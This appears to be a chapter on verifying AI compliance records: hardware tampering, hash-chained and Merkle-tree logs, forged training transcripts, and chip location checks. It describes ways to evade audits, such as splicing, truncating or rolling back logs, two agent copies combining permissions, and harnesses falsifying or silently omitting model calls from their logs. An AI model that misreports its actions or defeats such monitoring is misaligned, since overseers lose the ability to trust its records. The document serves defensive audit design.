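Seals and key-wiping sensors can reveal some hardware tampering. A chip whose keys have been wiped can no longer sign attestations, so a regulator can notice a break-in without visiting. But seals protect only what they enclose, so a seal around the processor alone would not reveal a TEE.fail attack, which goes through the memory slot.

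Ansari notes that inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest auditing Ansari describes includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips, but its proposers don't consider it feasible yet.

Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and its owner has altered 1% of them. If an inspector examines 300 chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. As with sampling data-centre traffic, this chance depends heavily on the share altered and very little on the total number of chips.

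| Altered chips out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | About 30 |
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Repeated visits help if the alterations stay in place. Four separate samples of 300 chips would raise the chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips from 26% to about 70%.

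These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip when they examine it. If they recognise only half, the 95% chance falls to 78%. The figures also assume that the owner can't predict which chips will be sampled or swap chips before inspectors reach them, and that the inspectors' list includes every chip. Comparing the sampled chips with one another would not reveal a backdoor added to all of them at the factory, so inspectors would need a trusted reference chip or design.

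A few altered chips matter more for some rules than for others. Ten chips add almost nothing to a training run that needs thousands, so inspecting a sample of chips works well for enforcing a limit on training. But a single altered server might be enough to fake a safety test, so inspectors should examine all of the few machines that run the tests or sign the results, and sample the rest.

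## Splicing, cutting and replaying of records

A history can be false even if every record in it is genuine. Even when an unaltered machine runs the approved safety test and the laboratory signs the true score, a developer can attach that score to a different model, leave out an earlier failed test, or present the score again a year later. The signature stays valid in each case because it covers only the contents of the record, not how someone uses it afterwards.

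### A hash chain by hand

A hash chain protects the order of a log. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and *H* is the hash function, then

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

starting from a fixed value *h*₀. Real hashes are far too long to work out by hand, so the table uses a toy version: start from 0, multiply the previous hash by 7, add a number standing for the entry, and keep the last two digits. This offers no security, but it links the entries in the same way. The pass mark is 70, and somebody later changes a score of 62 to 82.

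| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory receives the model | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2. Test starts | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| 3. Model scores 62 (changed to 82) | 62 (82) | 16 | 36 |
| 4. Laboratory reports the score | 35 | 47 | 87 |
| 5. Developer asks for a retest | 48 | 77 | 57 |

If the culprit changes only the score, a checker computes a hash of 36 for entry 3 but finds 16 in the log. Correcting that hash moves the mismatch to entry 4, and correcting entry 4 moves it to entry 5. But whoever controls the log can replace all three hashes and make the log consistent again.

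An outside checkpoint exposes the change. If the regulator noted on the day that the log had five entries and ended in 77, a log ending in 57 must be a different log. With a real hash function, the culprit could not feasibly find other entries that produce the old value.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the culprit deletes entries 3 to 5, entries 1 and 2 still give 14 and 22, so the shorter log passes every internal check. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) points out that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log that has lost its end looks like one that has not grown yet. The regulator's note of five entries would expose the cut, but a note made after entry 2 would not, because a checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it.

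BioFirewall is an open-source program that screens AI agents' plans for editing the human genome and records its decisions in a hash chain. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the log cannot detect tampering by its administrator, who also controls the checking and could cut the log short, or rewrite it from any point and recompute the rest of the chain. The chain does detect accidental damage and tampering by people without such access. If a secret key is mixed into the hashes, it also detects tampering by someone who can write to the log but does not have the key.

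Catching an administrator who tampers with a log requires someone else to hold the latest hash and entry count. BioFirewall can check its log against such a checkpoint, but the people who install it have to find an outside party to keep one.

### Five ways to misuse genuine records

None of these failures requires a stolen key or a broken algorithm.

| Failure | What somebody does | Example |
|---|---|---|
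| Splicing | Joins genuine records, or parts of them, into a sequence or context that never occurred | A small model passes the safety test. The developer attaches its pass to a larger model. |
| Truncation | Removes entries from the end of a log | An agent deletes a customer database. Its operator cuts the log just before the deletion. |
| Replay | Uses a genuine message again | A manager approves one payment of $5,000. The agent submits the approval twice and makes two payments. |
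| Rollback | Restores an old state that was once valid | A regulator bans an agent from sending email. The operator reinstalls last month's signed rule file, which allowed it. |
| Equivocation | Shows different parties different versions of a record | A developer shows the regulator a log containing a failed test. Customers get a log without it. |

A checkpoint exposes truncation but not replay, because a log can accurately record the same approval twice. Each approval needs a number that the gate accepts only once to prevent replay. The gate also needs a version counter to guard against rollback. This counter must only go up, and it must be kept where restoring a backup cannot reset it. Equivocation, in which people are given different versions of the log, can be detected only if those people compare their versions.

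Rollback is a particular problem for agents that edit their own code, because their owners may often want to restore an earlier version. Suppose an agent spends $80 of a $100 budget, and its owner then restores a copy saved before the spending. If the budget is stored in the copy, the agent has $100 again. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) avoids this by giving the restored agent a new sequence number and a new authorisation decision, so the $80 still counts as spent even if the code is identical to the old version.

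### Binding a record to its context

Splicing works when the signed message leaves out a link between two things, such as a test result and the model tested. If the laboratory signs only "passed with a score of 91", the developer can attach the pass to any model. The laboratory can prevent this by including the model's identity in the message it signs, provided the gate then checks that identity against the model presented.

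| Missing from the pass | Splice this allows | What the laboratory should add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One model's pass supports the release of another | The hash of the model's weights |
| Arguments | A test without web access supports the release of a model with it | The settings and tools used in the test |
| Version | A pass in last year's easier test counts as a pass in this year's | The hashes of the test and the rule file |
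| Time | A pass from before a new danger was known counts as current | The date, an independent time stamp and an expiry date |
| Position | The fifth attempt appears to be the first | The attempt number and the hash of the previous attempt's record |

It is easy to overlook where a test result falls in a sequence of attempts. If an unsafe model has a one-in-ten chance of passing a noisy test, 22 independent attempts give it a 90% chance of passing at least once. A regulator who sees only the successful attempt would have no reason to doubt it.

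If a manager approves an agent's action by signing only the word "approved", somebody can move the approval from a small payment to a large one. The signed text should include the agent, the action, the amount, the recipient, the policy version, an expiry time and a single-use random number.

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built a gate for AI agents in which each user's message carries a keyed code covering the user, the session, a hash of the text, a single-use number and the time. By default, the gate rejects a message if its time is more than 300 seconds off or if it has already seen the number. Every action the agent attempts must refer to the latest verified message. Someone who plants text therefore can't use the authority of a person who never wrote to the agent.

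The code doesn't cover the final action, because the agent chooses the recipient and amount after the user has sent the message. If a planted instruction takes effect while the agent is working for a legitimate user, only the gate's general rules, such as those on recipients and file paths, can stop it. In banking tests, the gate blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate first-time payment. Asking the user to sign the exact payment would cover the final action but interrupt the user every time, so it probably makes sense only for large or irreversible actions.

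Agents can also splice permissions. Suppose one copy of an agent is allowed to read confidential files and another is allowed to email outsiders. Together they can send those files to outsiders, which nobody approved. Zhu and Wang propose checking the complete action, including the data and its destination, against a single current permission. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 64 test runs. However, it does not authenticate callers or use public-key signatures, so the tests cover its logic but not its resistance to forgery.

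A record also needs a verified link to its issuer. *A forgery attack on the Block.co blockchain-based digital credential certification system* (2026) describes a fake degree certificate in the name of the researchers' own university, the Università Politecnica delle Marche. The researchers recorded its hash on the Bitcoin blockchain from an address unconnected with the university. The blockchain entry was real, but it shows only that somebody recorded the document. A checker also has to know which address belongs to the university.

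### Joining training runs

A *training transcript* is a record meant to prove how a developer trained a model. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved during training. A developer could hide the use of forbidden data by joining the beginning of one genuine run to the end of another, leaving out the part of the second run that used the data.

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in which an inspector reruns selected segments of training. They mainly wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, so they considered a thief who joins the record of a short training run of their own to a record of further training on a stolen model. Only the step at the join is false. In their experiments, each pass through the data took 390 steps, so an inspector who reran an average of one random step per pass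 would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding the join.

The join also makes the weights jump by about as much as two unrelated models differ. An inspector who reran the largest step in each pass would have caught the splice. Jia and colleagues also require the developer to publish a time-stamped signature of the transcript, so that nobody else can copy it and claim to have had it first.

Reruns never match the original exactly, because chips introduce small random differences. When Jia and colleagues repeated an entire run of a small image model, the result was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Repeating one step at a time gave nearly identical weights. The inspector therefore has to check short segments and accept small deviations, which makes forgery possible.

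Zhang and colleagues published the first attacks in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues could not get one of these attacks to work. They found that another worked only if the attacker controlled how often the developer saved the weights, which the inspector should decide. But they also found forgeries that took less computation and worked across different settings by exploiting the tolerance for small deviations and the predictable choice of which steps to check. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without better understanding how deep learning finds its solutions.

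*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts training transcripts for regulators. Forgery is harder to prevent in this setting because a developer that breaks the rules knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training cost. In the proposed design, AI chips record a hash of the weights in their memory at random times, and the developer must later produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The developer also has a chip log a hash of the data and settings before training begins. Nobody knows yet which weights the chips will record, so the developer can't work backwards from them to a false transcript.

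Shavit also considers the reverse of splicing, in which a developer reports one long run as several short ones, each starting where another ended. This could hide a run that exceeds a limit on training compute. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed, which the inspector can check. Jia and colleagues instead accept trained starting weights if they come with their own proof, which is more practical for developers who legitimately build on an existing model.

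Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested a transcript joined from two training runs of GPT-2, a small language model. As expected, the weights jumped at the join. A model is also temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, and this effect normally fades gradually, but after the join the model showed no trace of the first run's data. An inspector can check for this without retraining anything, and the new tests added only about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. Blending the weights gradually to disguise the jump did not work, because the blended versions failed this check for recent training data.

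Choi and colleagues also prevent the developer from substituting another dataset afterwards. They hash every item of training data, combine the hashes with a random number, and hash the result to get a seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one bit of one item would produce a completely different order.

This does not work for reinforcement learning, which frontier developers use widely, because the data does not exist until the model generates it. The tests also miss small additions of data, including some that could plant a backdoor.

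*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) comes closer to a practical system. Its software records every training step in a signed chain. Each record identifies the data used and contains compact fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser state (the running values used to adjust the weights) before and after the step. The state before each step must match the state after the previous one, so simply placing two runs end to end breaks the chain.

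A developer could still insert a false step, recorded as leading from one run to the other. The software therefore reruns a random 1% of steps. If it picks them independently, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false steps, but only a 1% chance of catching a false step when there is just one. A splice may need only one, so a regulator would probably also want to check for sudden jumps in the weights.

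Recording made training take up to 19% longer in a test with a two-billion-parameter model on two chips, a far smaller run than a frontier one. The system also depends on a signing program that runs, in disguised form, on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge, copy or alter it. This assumption may be reasonable for research leaderboards, their main application, but it is a weak basis for enforcing a law against a developer with skilled engineers.

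### Merkle trees, witnesses and public logs

The idea of linking records by their hashes goes back to Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), where the goal was to stop even a time-stamping service from backdating documents. In a large log, proving that an entry belongs to a simple chain can require a long stretch of the chain. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) uses a tree instead, which reduces the proof for one entry among 80 million from as much as 800 megabytes to 3 kilobytes.

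In a *Merkle tree*, the operator hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. If *L*₁ to *L*₅ are the hashes of the five entries in the laboratory's log, the tree is

*A* = *H*(*L*₁, *L*₂)
*B* = *H*(*L*₃, *L*₄)
*R*₄ = *H*(*A*, *B*)
*R*₅ = *H*(*R*₄, *L*₅).

*R*₄ was the root when the log had four entries, and *R*₅ is the root now.

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that the log contains the failing score in entry 3, the operator supplies that entry and the hashes *L*₄, *A* and *L*₅. The checker hashes the entry to get *L*₃, computes *B*, *R*₄ and *R*₅ in turn, and compares *R*₅ with a root from a trusted source. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing about 20 hashes for a million entries.

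A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the regulator saved *R*₄ yesterday and receives *R*₅ today. The operator supplies *L*₅, and the regulator checks that *H*(*R*₄, *L*₅) equals *R*₅. If it does, the new log begins with the same four entries as the old one. An operator who had changed the score overnight could not produce an *L*₅ that passes this check.

These proofs are only as good as the root the checker starts from. *Witnesses*, outsiders who vouch for roots, can provide a reliable one as follows:

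1. The operator sends each witness the new root, the number of entries and a consistency proof.
2. The witness checks the proof against the last root it signed.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new root and keeps a copy.
4. Auditors accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Requiring witness signatures also protects against equivocation. If auditors require signatures from three of five witnesses, any two accepted roots share at least one witness. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting histories, so the operator would need at least one dishonest witness to equivocate.

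Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013, uses Merkle trees to log the certificates that link websites to their public keys. When a certificate authority submits a certificate to a public log, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without such promises. Website owners and independent monitors search the logs for wrongly issued certificates and check that the operators keep their promises.

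The system makes it hard to use a false certificate in secret, but it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. In a public log of safety passes, consistency proofs would prevent the log's operator from quietly removing a false pass after somebody had used it. Test results are often confidential, so the log might have to contain only hashes. Outsiders could then check that the log had not changed but could not judge the tests. Witnesses also cannot vouch for an event that never entered the log.

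### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in a log for AI agents. For each action, the log records what the agent proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved the action, what actually ran and what changed. It also records the agent's sources, its code and any other agent that delegated the task. For real deployments, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend signing the approval together with the specific action, because a plain note of who approved it would be easy to splice onto a different action.

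The recorder links events in a hash chain and computes a Merkle root for every 100 events. It combines each root with the previous batch's root and publishes the result on a public blockchain. The blockchain serves as the outside checkpoint holder, so two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust.

| | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | All of these, with blockchain |
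|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per event | 20 µs | 48 µs | 49 µs | 48 µs |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 477 bytes | 512 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Detects edits and deletions | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Detects reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detects a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The recorder adds about 28 microseconds over plain logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues present 48 microseconds as the added time, but that is the total. On 38 real actions by coding agents, the increase was about 14 microseconds. About one event in a hundred takes about 30 milliseconds because the recorder closes a batch and signs it, though a working system could do this in the background. These delays are negligible for an agent reading files or calling online services.

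The detection rates are less informative than they look. The hash chain alone missed changes to the last of 10,000 events, because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle tree caught those changes only because the simulated attacker didn't alter the stored hashes. An administrator with full control could rebuild the tree as easily as the chain. Only the setup in the final column protects against the log's own operator, and only for batches already on the blockchain.

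At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of activity open to rewriting. Publishing 100,000 events this way would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network. Batches of ten would shorten that period to 10 seconds and raise the cost to about $23. An operator could also delay publication on purpose, so someone has to watch for late batches.

The blockchain holds only hashes, so it cannot be used to recover events that the operator loses or refuses to hand over. The recorder can encrypt each event with a separate key, which lets an operator show an auditor three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. A regulator could require the operator to deposit the encrypted events with an outside party as they occur. This would prevent the operator from destroying them, but the operator could still withhold the keys.

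## Actions and chips that leave no record

Hash chains, checkpoints and witnesses protect entries already in a log, but they don't show that every event has an entry. A log has *integrity* if nobody has altered its entries, and *completeness* if it contains every event it should. Financial auditors test the two separately. They start from the books to check that a recorded sale took place, and from outside evidence, such as a customer's confirmation, to check that the books include every sale.

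A signature cannot show that a log is complete, because it covers only the text somebody signs. If a developer tests a model privately, the model fails, and nobody records the result, the log of the developer's other tests still passes every check. No hash has changed, and no entry is missing from the chain.

### Claims that an auditor can check

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets out what an auditor needs to confirm a statement such as "a person approves every external email". A claim is *auditable* if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

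- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition, whatever the logs contain. A claim that does meet it gets one of three verdicts. It is *contradicted* if the records show that any action within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

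Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm's policy covers external emails with attachments. Before the agent sends one, a signed-in person must approve a *grant*, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The auditable claim, which is narrower than the firm's original statement, is that every such email the agent sent in March 2026 met version 3 of this policy.

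Three separate systems keep the records. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records the deliveries.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable | Settings don't show what the agent sent |
| All three records agree on an email, and the approval came four seconds before delivery | This email complied | Three separate writers confirm it |
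| The gateway delivered an email that a user confirmed in the agent's chat window, but the complete grant log has no grant for it | Claim contradicted | A confirmation in the agent's own interface is not a grant |
| The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for this email | A grant may have existed |
| The agent's signed log lists three emails, and the gateway lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email | A person may have sent it from the same account |

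In the last case the agent's log is hash-chained and its signatures are valid, and the extra email appears only in the gateway's list. But the gateway and the authorisation server also belong to the firm. They are independent enough if the auditor suspects the agent or the team running it, but much less so if the auditor suspects the firm's management.

### Why a party's own log is not enough

Zhao proves that the agent's log alone cannot support the claim. The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. In one possible history, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In another, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of the log.

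The log is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, however strong the cryptography is, because they cover only the entries the agent submitted, and those are the same in both histories.

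A violation is easier to show than compliance. One genuine email with no matching grant in a complete grant log is enough to contradict a claim of compliance, even if every other record is missing.

The proof is about certainty, but auditors often accept less. Zhao does not consider sampling, for example. A surprise inspection that finds no unlogged email is some evidence that the log is complete, but not proof. Zhao has also not yet tested the method on a real system.

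### Twenty-eight false logs

The program that runs an AI agent, called its *harness*, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually also writes the log. Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (2026), in which Dai, Yang and colleagues gave the coding harness Aider a hash chain over its own log and then made it falsify that log. In 14 runs Aider left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model had never produced.

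The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs. Dai and colleagues also kept a second log, written by a separate process that all traffic to and from the model had to pass through. Comparing the two logs revealed all 28 falsehoods.

Neither result is surprising, since a hash chain covers whatever the harness writes, and the team knew in advance what was false. A harder test used 84 runs with another company's model. The team fixed the comparison rules before the logs existed, then copied 66 of the logs and altered each copy in one place. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals.

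It also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, the log lacked calls the model had made, yet looked complete.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. In an earlier set of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of unaltered ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. Omissions were even harder to detect. When asked directly whether a log was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

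The second log can also be wrong. If the harness gives the model the same false test result that it writes in its own log, the traffic between them contains that false result too. The team caught all 11 of these cases because they also recorded whether each test process succeeded or failed.

An operator could also rewrite the second log. To check for this, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the log. But this check isn't possible when a developer runs its own model, because no outside provider has copies of the calls.

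### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Zhao reports that, under a July 2026 amendment, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether an AI agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product that contains it.

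The article doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. A company could therefore set up automatic logging and still have no independent evidence that its log is complete. Zhao suggests that standards bodies ask each deployment to name a second writer for every type of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. Technical standards for logging were still in preparation in September 2026, so they could in principle include this before the duty begins.

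### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling creates the same problem for hardware. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. An exporter's records can correctly list every chip's initial destination without showing any later transfers.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which would be enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote an October 2026 report on tracking chips from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET did not produce the estimate itself.

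Feldgoise says that researchers estimate the total from more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, without knowing what share remains hidden. If half is hidden, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times the known amount.

Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal some shipments that are missing from one of them. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Malaysia's figures alone would not have revealed this gap. However, trade statistics seldom match exactly, and the gap doesn't identify any particular smuggler or chip.

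### Locating a chip by signal delay

A ping-based location check, which times a chip's reply to a server at a known place (a landmark), gives a maximum distance. If the round trip takes time *t* and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *ct* / 2.

An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. If a landmark in Singapore receives an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

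Even when nobody is cheating, a chip also looks farther away than it is, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and equipment adds delays. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An error of that size corresponds to about a third of a millisecond in fibre. That accuracy is more than enough to tell Singapore from China but could leave doubt about a data centre near a border. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, accepts lower precision than GPS because a delay-based check is harder to fake.

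The check uses a key stored on the chip to establish which chip answered. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract that key. A machine at the approved site could then answer for a chip in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead, and their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.

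### Chips that do not answer

An owner can avoid location checks by keeping the chip offline. The landmark server then receives no reply to time, and the regulator can't tell whether the chip is broken, switched off or in another country. If the regulator doesn't know that the chip exists, it won't notice the missing reply.

IAPS recommends combining delay checks with a central chip registry. The regulator can then see which chips have not responded and send an inspector. Chips should be registered from the factory onward. According to Tavenner, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

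Even with a registry, a chip that stops reporting may not have been smuggled. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips and 1% of them are offline in any given week for ordinary reasons. If smugglers divert 1,000 chips, the regulator sees about 2,000 that aren't reporting, and about half of those are ordinary outages. Repeated checks would shorten the list as ordinary outages end, and owners could account for permanently failed chips by handing them over.

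CSET compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently met all four criteria. CSET then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks.

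Location checks can flag chips that are out of place, which gives investigators leads, and they force smugglers to spend money on evasion. Feldgoise does not expect the checks to end smuggling and thinks it is impossible to know how much they would deter. CSET considers ping-based checks the most viable method despite "serious limitations", and sees physical inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up leads.

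### NVIDIA's tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses signal delays and data from the servers. NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

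Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, less than a quarter of the number smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement. The announcement doesn't extend it to other buyers abroad, and a smuggler posing as an ordinary company would have no reason to install the tool voluntarily.

### The Chip Security Act

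The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports.

Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that on 8 December 2026 negotiators released an annual defence bill that includes the act. Both chambers of Congress still had to vote on the bill as of the next morning. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills for the package five days before the release.

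The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, complained publicly in March 2026 that chip tracking was infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's representatives privately assured Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that they could do it, but never put this in writing. NVIDIA has since expanded Fleet Intelligence, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain, at least for customers who cooperate.

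NVIDIA has also said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, replies that the bill cannot be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This meets the objection but limits what the law could achieve, because a chip that stops responding would keep working.

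Other critics doubt that a chip's location reveals much about who uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The problem can also arise inside the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two NVIDIA customers in California with Chinese owners. A location check would correctly place their chips in a permitted country, so regulators need separate rules on who may own or rent computing power.

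In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules on remote access that require licences to export advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) cites a reseller who said that honest customers in Malaysia now face extra compliance requirements. The reseller was willing to adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if it helped customers get approval.

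Inspections are an alternative for data centres that stay offline. Rehman argues for random or short-notice visits, objecting that the committee's text specifies only "periodic" ones. An owner who knows the date could bring diverted chips back for the day.

### A record kept by someone else

The remedy for both unlogged actions and missing chips is a second record, kept by someone the audited party doesn't control, at a point every action or chip must pass through. An auditor then compares it with the audited party's own record. The second record of an agent's actions could be kept at a mail gateway or at the connection to the model. The record of chips starts at the factory and continues with regular checks by landmarks and inspectors.

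The loss of privacy depends on what the second record contains. A full log of traffic with a model includes everything users tell the agent, such as medical details or legal advice. In one set of runs by Dai and colleagues, such a log needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it was used to check, and the form they used needed 2.78 times as much.

Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to reach a verdict and limiting who can see them and for how long. A mail gateway could record the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash without keeping the email's text. But the list of recipients might still reveal a confidential deal or a journalist's source. Hashing the addresses would hide little, because anyone could hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches.

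A delay check reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it computes, which supports the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's argument that location checks need not enable government surveillance. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including data about the servers and the condition of their chips, so how much it affects privacy depends on what NVIDIA keeps and shares.

The second record also covers only what the system writing it can detect. A mail gateway, for example, doesn't record a file that an agent uploads through a web form. In their harder test, Dai and colleagues closed such gaps by routing all of each run's outbound network traffic through the logging process. A company could do the same, but it would have to block every other connection its agents use, including some that they need for legitimate work.

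No government can confine chips in this way once they leave the factory. A registry could list every new chip from the manufacturers it covers, but it would not include chips smuggled into China before it began or chips that Chinese companies make for themselves.

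## Denial of service and the choice between stopping and carrying on

*Denial of service* against an enforcement system makes its checks unavailable or causes them to block permitted actions. An attacker can do this without breaking the rule or altering the keys, the rule file or the records. An overloaded server or an expired certificate has the same effect, even without an attacker.

In October 2026, GoDaddy revoked 404,607 of the certificates it had issued to websites after finding certificate-policy errors (Ahmed, 2026, *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors*). Revocation is meant to stop thieves and impostors, but these revocations affected lawful sites, including some run by the government of Gibraltar.

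### Failing closed and failing open

A gate that cannot complete a check either fails closed and refuses the waiting action, or fails open and lets it through. Anyone who can disable the check can therefore halt every system behind a gate that fails closed, or get a forbidden action through one that fails open.

Suppose an attacker floods a gate with so many requests that it can check only a random tenth of them. If the gate blocks unchecked actions (fails closed), 90% of legitimate work stops. If it allows them (fails open), a forbidden action has a 90% chance of getting through, and an attacker who tries twice has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

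Whether the gate should fail open or closed depends partly on who would want it to be down. Under the release rule, a developer with an untested model would benefit from an outage if the gate failed open. The developer's staff may run the network that the gate depends on, so they could cause an outage and call it an accident. If the gate fails closed, the developer has a strong reason to keep it running, but a competitor, an extortionist or a hostile state gains a way to stop the developer's business.

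### False alarms

Failing closed also means that false alarms interrupt service. Suppose a system shuts down whenever a check finds a mismatch, and one check in 10 million reports a mismatch that isn't real, perhaps because of a memory error or a half-finished update. At a million checks a day, the system shuts down wrongly once every ten days on average. An operator with 1,000 such systems would have about 100 false shutdowns a day.

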